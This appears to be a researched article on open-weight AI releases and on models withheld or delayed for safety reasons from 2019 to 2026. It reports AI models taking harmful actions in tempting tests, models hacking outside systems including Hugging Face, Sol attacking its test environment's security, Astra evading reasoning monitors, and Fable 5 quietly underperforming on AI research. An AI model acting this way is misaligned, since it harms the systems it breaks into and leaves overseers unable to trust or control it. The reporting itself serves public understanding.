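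This argument supports giving everyone access to powerful AI, but it does not by itself show that anyone should publish weights, and most of Zuckerberg's plan was for free or cheap services run by Meta. An argument for publishing weights would have to add that a company can change or withdraw a service, so people who depend on it have less power than people with their own copy. That concern applies most of all to the best models, but Zuckerberg promised to release only "some" models and elsewhere in the essay called even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable".

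His approach to biological weapons is poorly suited to open weights. He proposed tighter control of dangerous materials, which he thought easier to regulate than knowledge, and faster approval of new treatments. Both would help. He also noted that attacks had been rare although people had long been able to make harmful compounds, and wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Meta could then restrict a service, but it could not withdraw weights that people had already downloaded.

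Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had turned safety into a question of who holds AI, when it is also uncertain whether anyone can control it. Zuckerberg did address control, reasoning that people will not trust an agent that acts against their interests, so developers will have solved the problem by the time billions of people use such agents and examine what they do. But people can judge an agent only by what they see it do, which is mostly routine work. When Meta's testers put Muse Spark in simulated situations designed to tempt an agent to misbehave, it took harmful actions 47.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Muse Spark was already running Meta's assistant, though the assistant could not yet act as freely as the model could in the test.

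Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation that wants to pause advanced AI development, pointed to recent cases in which AI models, one of them Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) also reports the views of Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future. Lane agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter, because people need them to defend systems such as voting and benefits against AI hackers. But he thought that if everyone used Meta's models, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were fully open.

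### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

With the essay, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30B model derived from Muse Spark that can run on a personal computer. Glimmer is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). This licence is more permissive than that of any Llama model. It allows companies of any size to use Glimmer and does not exclude Europeans.

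Meta also promised to publish a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and released it as Muse Spark Open a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October 2026. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the same model as Muse Spark 1.2. By then Meta had released version 1.3 and a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, without publishing the weights of either.

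Muse Spark Open has 816B parameters, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so size evidently did not stop Meta from publishing it. Meta advertised that the model could run at home on two Apple Mac Studio computers. At eight bits per weight, it takes up 816 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each. Speed depends on how fast the computers can read the weights needed for each token. Muse Spark Open uses 42B weights per token, or 42 gigabytes. Each computer reads 1,200 gigabytes a second, so if they take turns, they can generate at most about 29 tokens a second. If the model used all 816B weights for every token, the limit would be about 1.5. A small company could afford two such computers, though most households could not, whereas Llama 3.1 405B needed a data-centre server at the same precision.

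Meta released the larger model under a new licence, the Muse Model License, instead of Apache 2.0. The licence has "limited commercial terms" under which "many developers" can use the model for free, so some businesses need another arrangement with Meta. Meta also called the model the most capable American open-weight model to date, a comparison that excludes Chinese models. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) is a fair headline for the release.

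### Was the open version safe to publish?

Meta released Muse Spark Open, a later version of Muse Spark, six months after the closed original, which it had rated high risk without safeguards. Meta gave the open model additional safety training because people would be able to download it. It also tested the model under its Superintelligence Scaling Framework and reported that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report later.

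The extra training makes the model safer for businesses that offer it to the public unaltered. It protects much less against someone who fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss by doing this before publishing it, but Meta did not mention such a test in its announcement. Meta also did not explain whether the new version had turned out less dangerous than the one it tested in April, whether equally capable open models had changed the comparison, or whether it had changed its criteria.

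Meta had told outsiders to expect such an explanation. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 policy that covered the closed model, required the company to update its safety report promptly if a closed model became open. The policy also required testers to consider how people might enhance a model in the setting where Meta planned to release it. Because Meta published the weights before the full report, outsiders could not check the decision while Meta could still change it.

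In April, either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk could approve a release. Zuckerberg wrote in August that no one, including him, should decide alone, and that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. This is an improvement, because Wang's unit no longer sets the standard for its own models. But it is unclear whether the directors could stop a release. Zuckerberg also controls 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to Fortune, so the directors depend on him for their seats.

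### Why Meta published again

Some critics attribute the return to Meta's weak position. The blog post *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”* argues that a leader such as OpenAI wants to limit access to paying customers, while a laggard like Meta wants to "empower everyone" to catch up. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) also describes Meta's strategy as struggling.

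Meta was behind both in 2025, when it turned away from open weights, and in 2026, when it partly returned, so being behind cannot fully explain the return. By August 2026, however, it had newer models to sell, so it could publish an older one to win back developers without giving away its best product. Wang said in October that Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, citing security and performance. OpenAI had followed the same policy with gpt-oss. The policy is also reasonable for safety, provided that the older model is safe enough to publish.

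Zuckerberg also wanted to influence American policy. He argued in the essay that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead, and that the government should not restrict foreign open models. He also argued that developers should be free to use distillation, which the Trump administration wanted to stop Chinese companies from using. These arguments are more persuasive from a company that publishes models itself. Wang hoped to keep the centre of open-source AI in the United States, and he welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open because he thought they would adopt some of its principles too. They might, but they could also train the principles out.

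European law gives Meta a smaller incentive to release open models. Kitson links Meta's decision to the AI Act's exemption for open-source models. The exemption could help with Muse Glimmer, but it probably does not cover Muse Spark Open, because the European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that the exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk, a category that includes frontier models.

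Developers who adopt Muse Spark Open have a copy that Meta cannot take back, but they have no assurance of a successor. When Meta released version 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would ever publish that version's weights.

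## 2019–2026: Models withheld, delayed or withdrawn for safety reasons

Developers have withheld, delayed or withdrawn models for stated safety reasons, whereas Meta shelved Behemoth because it performed poorly. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 on safety grounds in 2019, and it cited safety tests when it delayed gpt-oss a second time in 2025. Developers mostly withdrew models in response to complaints or their own mistakes. They held models back because of test results, general worries about misuse or, in one case, a government's request.

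### Models withdrawn after release

On 15 November 2022, Meta launched Galactica, a 120B-parameter model trained on scientific papers and reference works, and a public demo website. Meta presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to write nonsense in the confident style of a reference work, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the website down after three days but left the weights online for non-commercial use, so anyone able to run a large model could still produce fake science with it.

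Stanford closed its Alpaca demo in March 2023, citing the cost of hosting it and the weakness of its content filters. The researchers left their training data and code public, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could repeat the work cheaply.

Microsoft could not fully withdraw WizardLM-2, a family of fine-tuned models, because it had published the weights. Its researchers released the models on 15 April 2024 and deleted the files about a day later. They said they had accidentally skipped a toxicity test that the company required before any release. By then users had downloaded the files, and they reposted copies on Hugging Face, as the Apache 2.0 licence allowed.

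In autumn 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, had complained that Gemma generated a false accusation of rape against her, with links to news articles that did not exist. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. It kept the model available through its API and as a download.

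Meta, Stanford and Google stopped online use of their models at once by switching off access. This suited their problem, because most people who might have believed Galactica's or Gemma's output would never have installed a model themselves. Microsoft could delete only its own copy of WizardLM-2. None of the four withdrawals prevented a determined user from using the model.

### An early Claude and two voice models

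Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that the company had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 started one, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". He was describing his own company's restraint more than two years later, and the reason he gave was uncertainty about a new technology rather than a specific danger found in testing.

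In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording. The company published a paper and samples but withheld the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse. In March 2024 OpenAI announced a similar system, Voice Engine, which needed 15 seconds of speech. OpenAI let a small group of partners use it on condition that they did not imitate anyone without consent, and it advised banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. A year later OpenAI had still not opened voice cloning to the public, although it used the same technology for the preset voices in its products.

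Neither company published an estimate of how much harm its system would do, but the danger was real. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. The voice was made with a product that the start-up ElevenLabs was already selling. The availability of such a product is the main reason to doubt that withholding Voice Engine prevented much harm.

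### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers, and wanted defenders to have them first. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use.

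Anthropic's evidence was much more specific than anything OpenAI had offered for GPT-2. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the computer. The makers had fixed these examples before the announcement. For many others, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from its written findings that reveal nothing about the flaws but let Anthropic prove later that it had found them.

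The UK government's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos Preview was a real advance, then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had passed 52.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 also became the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, though the network had no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes. The institute thought these skills were emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any leading developer's models would acquire them even if the developer wasn't trying to build a hacking tool.

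Anthropic gradually widened access to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Approved organisations got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

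### GPT-5.6 and the US government

Later that month the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline. The government could force a complete withdrawal because Anthropic, unlike Microsoft with WizardLM-2, was able to carry one out.

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June it began a preview for organisations that the government had approved; *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives their number as about 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for the limit and that OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from users, including people defending computer systems. According to The Information, Altman told staff that accepting the request was the best way to reach a wide release quickly.

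OpenAI's own tests gave only moderate grounds for a delay. The flagship version, Sol, matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and generated about a third as much text. In the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the components of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack unaided. OpenAI therefore placed it below Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for ways around the model's safeguards.

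CAISI, the government centre that had evaluated DeepSeek's models, tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks.

Accounts differed on whether the government had approved anything. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that ruled out compulsory licensing. The official was right about the law, but the government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to take its best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach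 "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report critics' concern that a system without published criteria or a right of appeal would let officials favour some companies over others. That concern is reasonable even if the tests were worthwhile.

### Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its next model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when told only the goal.

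The level determines when safeguards must be in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks of a High model sufficiently before releasing it. For a Critical model, it must also do so during development, because the model could cause damage without being released. OpenAI had seen how in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test for which it had switched off its usual safeguards. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

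On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two zero-day flaws that nobody had planted. Working with experts, it then broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. These results meet the first definition of Critical fairly directly and make OpenAI's rating hard to dismiss as publicity.

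OpenAI nevertheless judged the model safe to release with new protections. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Separate filters and checks on users' accounts were meant to catch the requests it did not refuse. OpenAI also tested the models in a scenario based on the Hugging Face break-in, giving them extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

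OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Only a small group of testers could use the model's strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks that had nothing to do with security. Axios reported that the limits would also hinder some agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

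The monitoring was the weakest part of the case. OpenAI relied partly on programs that read the model's reasoning and stop the model if it plans something unauthorised. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Astra misbehaved less than Sol overall, so this did not make the release reckless. But OpenAI had set the threshold, run most of the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough, all within four weeks of its first warning.

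### Anthropic's pauses of November 2026

Anthropic went further on 30 November by holding back models it had not yet named. Amodei disclosed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes a passage describing the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

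The six weeks in that headline refer to pretraining of Anthropic's next model, which the company had put off from November to January to better protect the weights against theft and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). The pause on releases has no fixed length and ends when Anthropic judges its own classifiers good enough. Outsiders will find that hard to check, though Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and other organisations access similar to that of its employees.

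*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

### Safety as a cover for commercial motives

Critics have made this charge since GPT-2. It is most plausible when a company withholds a model's weights but sells access to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. It is less plausible when the company also holds back the service, because it gives up revenue. Anthropic held back both with the first Claude and again in November 2026, and OpenAI did so for some weeks with Astra.

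A company can still gain from restricting a model, since announcing that it is too dangerous to sell advertises its strength. Anthropic also planned to charge approved Mythos users $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. Altman dismissed the restriction as "fear-based marketing", according to Machine Herald (2026), which cites TechCrunch. But the flaws were real, and the British tests supported Anthropic's description of the model. Days after Altman's remark, OpenAI restricted its own GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders.

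The charge fits one feature of Fable 5 better. At launch, Anthropic made the model perform worse on some AI research without telling the user. Anthropic has safety reasons to worry about AI that speeds up AI research, but the limit would also have hampered its competitors, and because it was hidden, it was hard to tell apart from sabotage. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the limit "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the model so that it refuses such requests openly or passes them to a weaker model, as *Behold Mythos!* describes.

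Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after it announced the training delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. The rise is poor evidence of a commercial motive for the delay, because rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had spread that weekend and may also have moved the price. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, gives a fairer summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writing that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is against its own interests.

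### How long the capabilities stayed unavailable

The other common objection is that holding a model back is pointless because a rival will soon offer the same thing. The table shows how long each capability stayed scarce. The date for the early Claude is based on the assumption that Anthropic's six-month delay ended with the launch in March 2023.

| Capability | Held back from | What made it available | Time |
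|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude | About September 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Two to three months |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | ElevenLabs' service, January 2023; the downloadable model XTTS, September 2023 | None; three months for weights |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | ElevenLabs and XTTS | None |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, by 30 April | 23 days at most |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI's own release, 9 July | 13 days |
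| Astra, without its strongest hacking abilities | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's own release, from 3 September | About four weeks |

No capability in the table stayed scarce for more than about three months. The objection is correct for the voice models, because fraudsters could buy a similar tool before Meta and OpenAI announced theirs. By withholding their models, the two companies avoided adding to the number of suppliers but did not keep voice cloning from anyone.

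The 23-day figure for Mythos needs qualifying. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, added that a smaller and cheaper model could do as well with more guidance from the user. The ability may therefore never have been scarce for skilled attackers. But OpenAI restricted the public version of GPT-5.5, so less skilled attackers still faced an obstacle that they would not face with downloaded weights.

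Even a short head start can help if defenders use it. Anthropic's partners had worked with Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, and the developers of OpenBSD and Linux had already fixed some of the flaws it found. Fixing thousands of flaws takes much longer, though. Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, about four times as long as Mythos stayed ahead of GPT-5.5.

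The more important deadline is therefore the arrival of an open-weight model as good as Mythos. Amodei wrote in his November essay that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A lead of that length, counted from April 2026, would put an open-weight equivalent between October 2026 and April 2027.

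## How far did one release cause the next?

Open-weight releases only partly caused one another. In a common account, the LLaMA leak led developers in Abu Dhabi and Paris to publish their own models, and DeepSeek's release of R1 then led Baidu and OpenAI to do the same. But some of the later models were in training before the release that supposedly inspired them, and most of the companies had other reasons to publish.

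Three kinds of evidence can test a link between two releases: what the decision-makers said, whether the later project had already begun, and whether the later model reused the earlier one's design, outputs or weights. In the table, "documented" means the people responsible confirmed the link, "plausible" means the timing and motive fit but nobody has confirmed it, and "weak" means the later release was planned before the earlier one happened or something else explains it better. The decision to publish has its own column because a company can copy a design without publishing the result.

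| Earlier release | Later release | Influence on the decision to publish | Technical inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Falcon-40B, May 2023 | Weak | None known |
| LLaMA | Llama 2, July 2023 | Documented | Documented |
| LLaMA | Mistral 7B, Sept 2023 | Plausible | Plausible |
| Llama 2 | Gemma, Feb 2024 | Plausible | None known |
| Llama 2 | Grok-1, March 2024 | Weak | None known |
| Gemma and Grok-1 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Weak | None known |
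| DeepSeek-R1 | ERNIE 4.5, June 2025 | Documented | None known |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Plausible | Documented |
| DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss, Aug 2025 | Documented, as one factor | None known |
| Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max, Aug 2026 | Plausible | None known |
| Kimi K3 | Muse Glimmer, Aug 2026 | Weak | None known |

### 2023: after the LLaMA leak

LLaMA cannot have been the reason TII built Falcon-40B. Training started in December 2022 and took two months, according to TII's model description on Hugging Face, so it ended at about the time Meta announced LLaMA.

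TII could still have had LLaMA in mind when it chose Falcon's terms. TII's description of Falcon lists LLaMA first among the models it beat, but the list also includes RedPajama and MPT, two model families that other groups had released under Apache 2.0 in early May. A start-up choosing a model later that month could have used either for free. These free alternatives probably did more to make TII drop Falcon's royalty than LLaMA did, since businesses could not use LLaMA at all. LLaMA contributed indirectly, because Together had started RedPajama to recreate LLaMA's training data.

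The evidence that LLaMA led to Llama 2 is much stronger, because Zuckerberg told investors that LLaMA's unexpectedly wide adoption had encouraged Meta to make a successor. He did not credit the leak, though many adopters had no other way to get the weights.

Mistral benefited from Meta mainly through people, since two of its founders had worked on LLaMA. They started the company before Llama 2 came out, but Llama 2 later helped them sell a closed model, which leaked as "miqu".

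Some licences loosened that year and others tightened. LLaMA's terms in February allowed only research, while Mistral 7B came out in September under the Apache licence. But TII tightened its terms that same month with Falcon-180B, and Mistral began charging businesses for its better models a few months later. Developers usually set looser terms for models that were cheap to train and stricter terms for those they hoped to earn money from, which explains the pattern better than a race to be open. DeepSeek is the clearest exception, since it released a model as large as R1 under the MIT licence.

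### 2024: Gemma, Grok-1 and Llama 3.1

Google released Gemma in 2B and 7B sizes on 21 February 2024. Its licence terms allowed commercial use but prohibited a list of harmful uses. Google built the models with the research behind Gemini, its closed flagship, and compared them with Llama 2 at launch. The Google engineer's leaked "moat" memo of May 2023 had recommended publishing the weights of small models. Gemma fits that advice closely, but nobody at Google has confirmed that the memo led to it. Google had also been publishing smaller language models since BERT, so it may have been returning to an earlier practice.

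Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 314B parameters, under Apache 2.0 on 17 March 2024. It was far larger than any Llama model then available. The most likely trigger was Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. He sued on 29 February, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its promise of openness, while xAI's own model was still closed. He announced the Grok-1 release 11 days later. The weights were those of the base model, which had finished training the previous October and had not been fine-tuned for conversation. Later in March, xAI announced an improved version, Grok-1.5, but kept its weights private.

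Neither release could have caused Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg had said in January 2024 that Meta was already training Llama 3, and Meta had been publishing its main models for a year. Competition might explain why Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to train other models, since Mistral's Apache-licensed models had no such ban, but Meta did not give that as a reason.

### 2025: how Baidu and OpenAI reacted to R1

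The best evidence for a chain reaction comes from the Chinese search company Baidu, whose chief executive, Robin Li, had been a prominent advocate of closed models. On an earnings call on 18 February 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, he explained why Baidu would publish its next flagship family, ERNIE 4.5. "One thing we learned from DeepSeek", he said, was that publishing a model can greatly speed up its adoption (quoted by the TMTPost journalist Li, 2025). Baidu released ten versions under Apache 2.0 that June, which The Decoder called a major reversal.

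Other Chinese companies also released more of their work openly. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* counts more than 100 Baidu releases on its site in 2025, after none in 2024, while ByteDance and Tencent published eight to nine times as many as before. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example, in public and in private. But Chinese organizations were already releasing models openly before DeepSeek published anything. Alibaba had published Qwen-7B, and Tsinghua University had released GLM-130B a year before that.

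OpenAI's case is more mixed. Altman made his "wrong side of history" remark on Reddit on 31 January 2025, 11 days after R1, when a user asked about releasing weights. His full answer, which Willison reproduces, is much more guarded than that phrase. Altman said that OpenAI was discussing the idea, but that some colleagues did not share his view and it was "not our current highest priority". Two months later he announced an open model.

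In August he was more direct, telling CNBC that without gpt-oss the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He said this "loomed large" in the decision but was not the only factor (NDTV carries the remarks). A chief executive's own account of the cause is strong evidence, though this one also made gpt-oss sound patriotic. Customers' demand for models they could adapt was another reason, and people in the industry told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's shrinking lead also made complete secrecy harder to justify.

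The blog Interconnected argues that R1 helped bring about gpt-oss and points out that both are reasoning models. OpenAI already knew how to build one, because it had launched o1 before R1 came out. But Chinese releases helped OpenAI justify publishing gpt-oss, since its safety study used them as a baseline. R1 probably turned an internal discussion into a project. Without R1, OpenAI might well have released an open model eventually, though perhaps not in 2025.

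### What Kimi K2 took from DeepSeek

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025. It had about a trillion parameters, about 50% more than DeepSeek-V3. According to Shaowei Liu, an engineer who worked on it, Moonshot tested many alternatives to V3's architecture before training, and none did better. Liu said the company was already changing the training algorithm and the model's size and did not want to add an unproven design, so it decided to "inherit DSv3's architecture wholesale" and adjust only the settings.

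Moonshot mainly adjusted the numbers of experts and attention heads. It raised the number of experts from 256 to 384, still using eight for each token. This improved the model without adding to the calculations per token, but each processor had to read about 2.5 gigabytes more from memory. To compensate, Moonshot halved the number of attention heads, the parts of a model that relate each token to earlier ones, from 128 to 64. That saved about 5 gigabytes, and Liu reports that K2 cost no more to run than V3.

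Moonshot's use of DeepSeek's technical work is the best-documented case in this history of one company building on another's. Moonshot trained its own weights instead of reusing DeepSeek's, but it needed DeepSeek's detailed technical report. An equally frank paper about a closed model might have helped it nearly as much.

The line goes back further. DeepSeek wrote in the paper on its first language model, from 2023, that the details of the design largely followed LLaMA's. The design had changed a great deal by V3, so K2 is at most a distant descendant of LLaMA. Similar designs alone are poor evidence of copying. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) puts V3, Qwen3 and K2 on the same main line of development, but the three companies behind them could all draw on the same published research.

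The decision to publish K2 is harder to trace to DeepSeek. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a translated post by one of K2's developers, who gave reputation as the first reason, because a closed K2 would have attracted much less attention. The second was help from outsiders, who within 24 hours had produced a compressed version and one for Apple computers, work that Moonshot lacked the staff to do. The third was that publication forces a company to build a better model, because it cannot hide weaknesses behind a polished product. DeepSeek's fame had shown the value of attention, and Moonshot was trying to regain lost ground in China, as Reuters' *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave* (2025) noted. This makes DeepSeek's influence plausible, but the translated reasons do not mention the company.

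### Kimi K3 and the debate in Washington

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4, and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models tested. Beijing's city government promoted the architecture as "self-developed". Much of it is, but Moonshot's diagram includes a form of multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method of compressing what a model stores about earlier text. DeepSeek may have borrowed from Moonshot too, since V4 uses Muon, the training algorithm that Moonshot had used for K2 (Machine Heart's *How DeepSeek and Kimi’s Open‑Source Collaboration Is Redefining China’s AI Landscape*).

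Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July under a stricter licence than K2's, which required only very large businesses to display the model's name. K3's licence requires a company that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months (Willison, 2026). Three months later, Mistral wrote a similar clause for Large 4. Mistral may have followed Moonshot's example, although TII had used the idea in 2023.

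Alibaba promised the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, after keeping the previous year's Qwen3-Max closed. K3 had just become the largest open-weight model, so Alibaba had an obvious reason to respond, but the timing is the only evidence that K3 prompted the promise.

In the United States, K3 revived proposals to restrict Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, lists several that officials had considered, including trade blacklisting, security warnings and making American hosts liable for compromised models. Officials now favoured gradual discouragement over a ban. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". A coalition including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral also signed a letter defending open models, according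 to IDC (2026).

Meta published Muse Glimmer two weeks after K3's weights came out, and Zuckerberg published an essay the same day opposing restrictions on foreign models. K3 may have affected the release's timing and the essay's argument, but it did not cause Meta's plan to publish some models again, which Axios had reported in April.

By mid-October the government had not banned Chinese models from the commercial market. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a Senate defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from using Chinese models or any model substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Such a rule would matter to developers choosing a base model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 on a version of Kimi. The investor Tunguz thought the choice sensible because that version was eight weeks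 old, while gpt-oss was eight months old.

In November the administration was discussing a milder measure that would require companies using Chinese models to say so on their websites. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) names Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, as one company the measure would cover. It was unclear whether it would become a formal rule. Either measure would raise demand for American open weights, and suppliers are already appearing. The start-up Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its 501B model Beam in October.

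### Costs, national strategy and business models

Cheaper training is one rival explanation. DeepSeek's V3 was inexpensive to train, and an unnamed source told CNBC that K2 Thinking, a later version of K2, had cost $4.6 million to train, a figure CNBC could not verify. Low costs explain why so many companies had a good model to publish, but not why they gave the models away, since a model that is cheap to train can still be sold.

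National strategy explains the release of Falcon in Abu Dhabi, where the state paid for the model and wanted the prestige, better than it explains the Chinese releases. China's government had promoted AI since at least 2017, but DeepSeek, Baidu and Moonshot had all published their models before the State Council set targets in August 2025 for spreading AI through the economy. The targets are for more than 70 per cent adoption in six key sectors by 2027 (Caixin Global, 2026). Free models suit these targets well, so the policy may encourage companies to keep releasing them.

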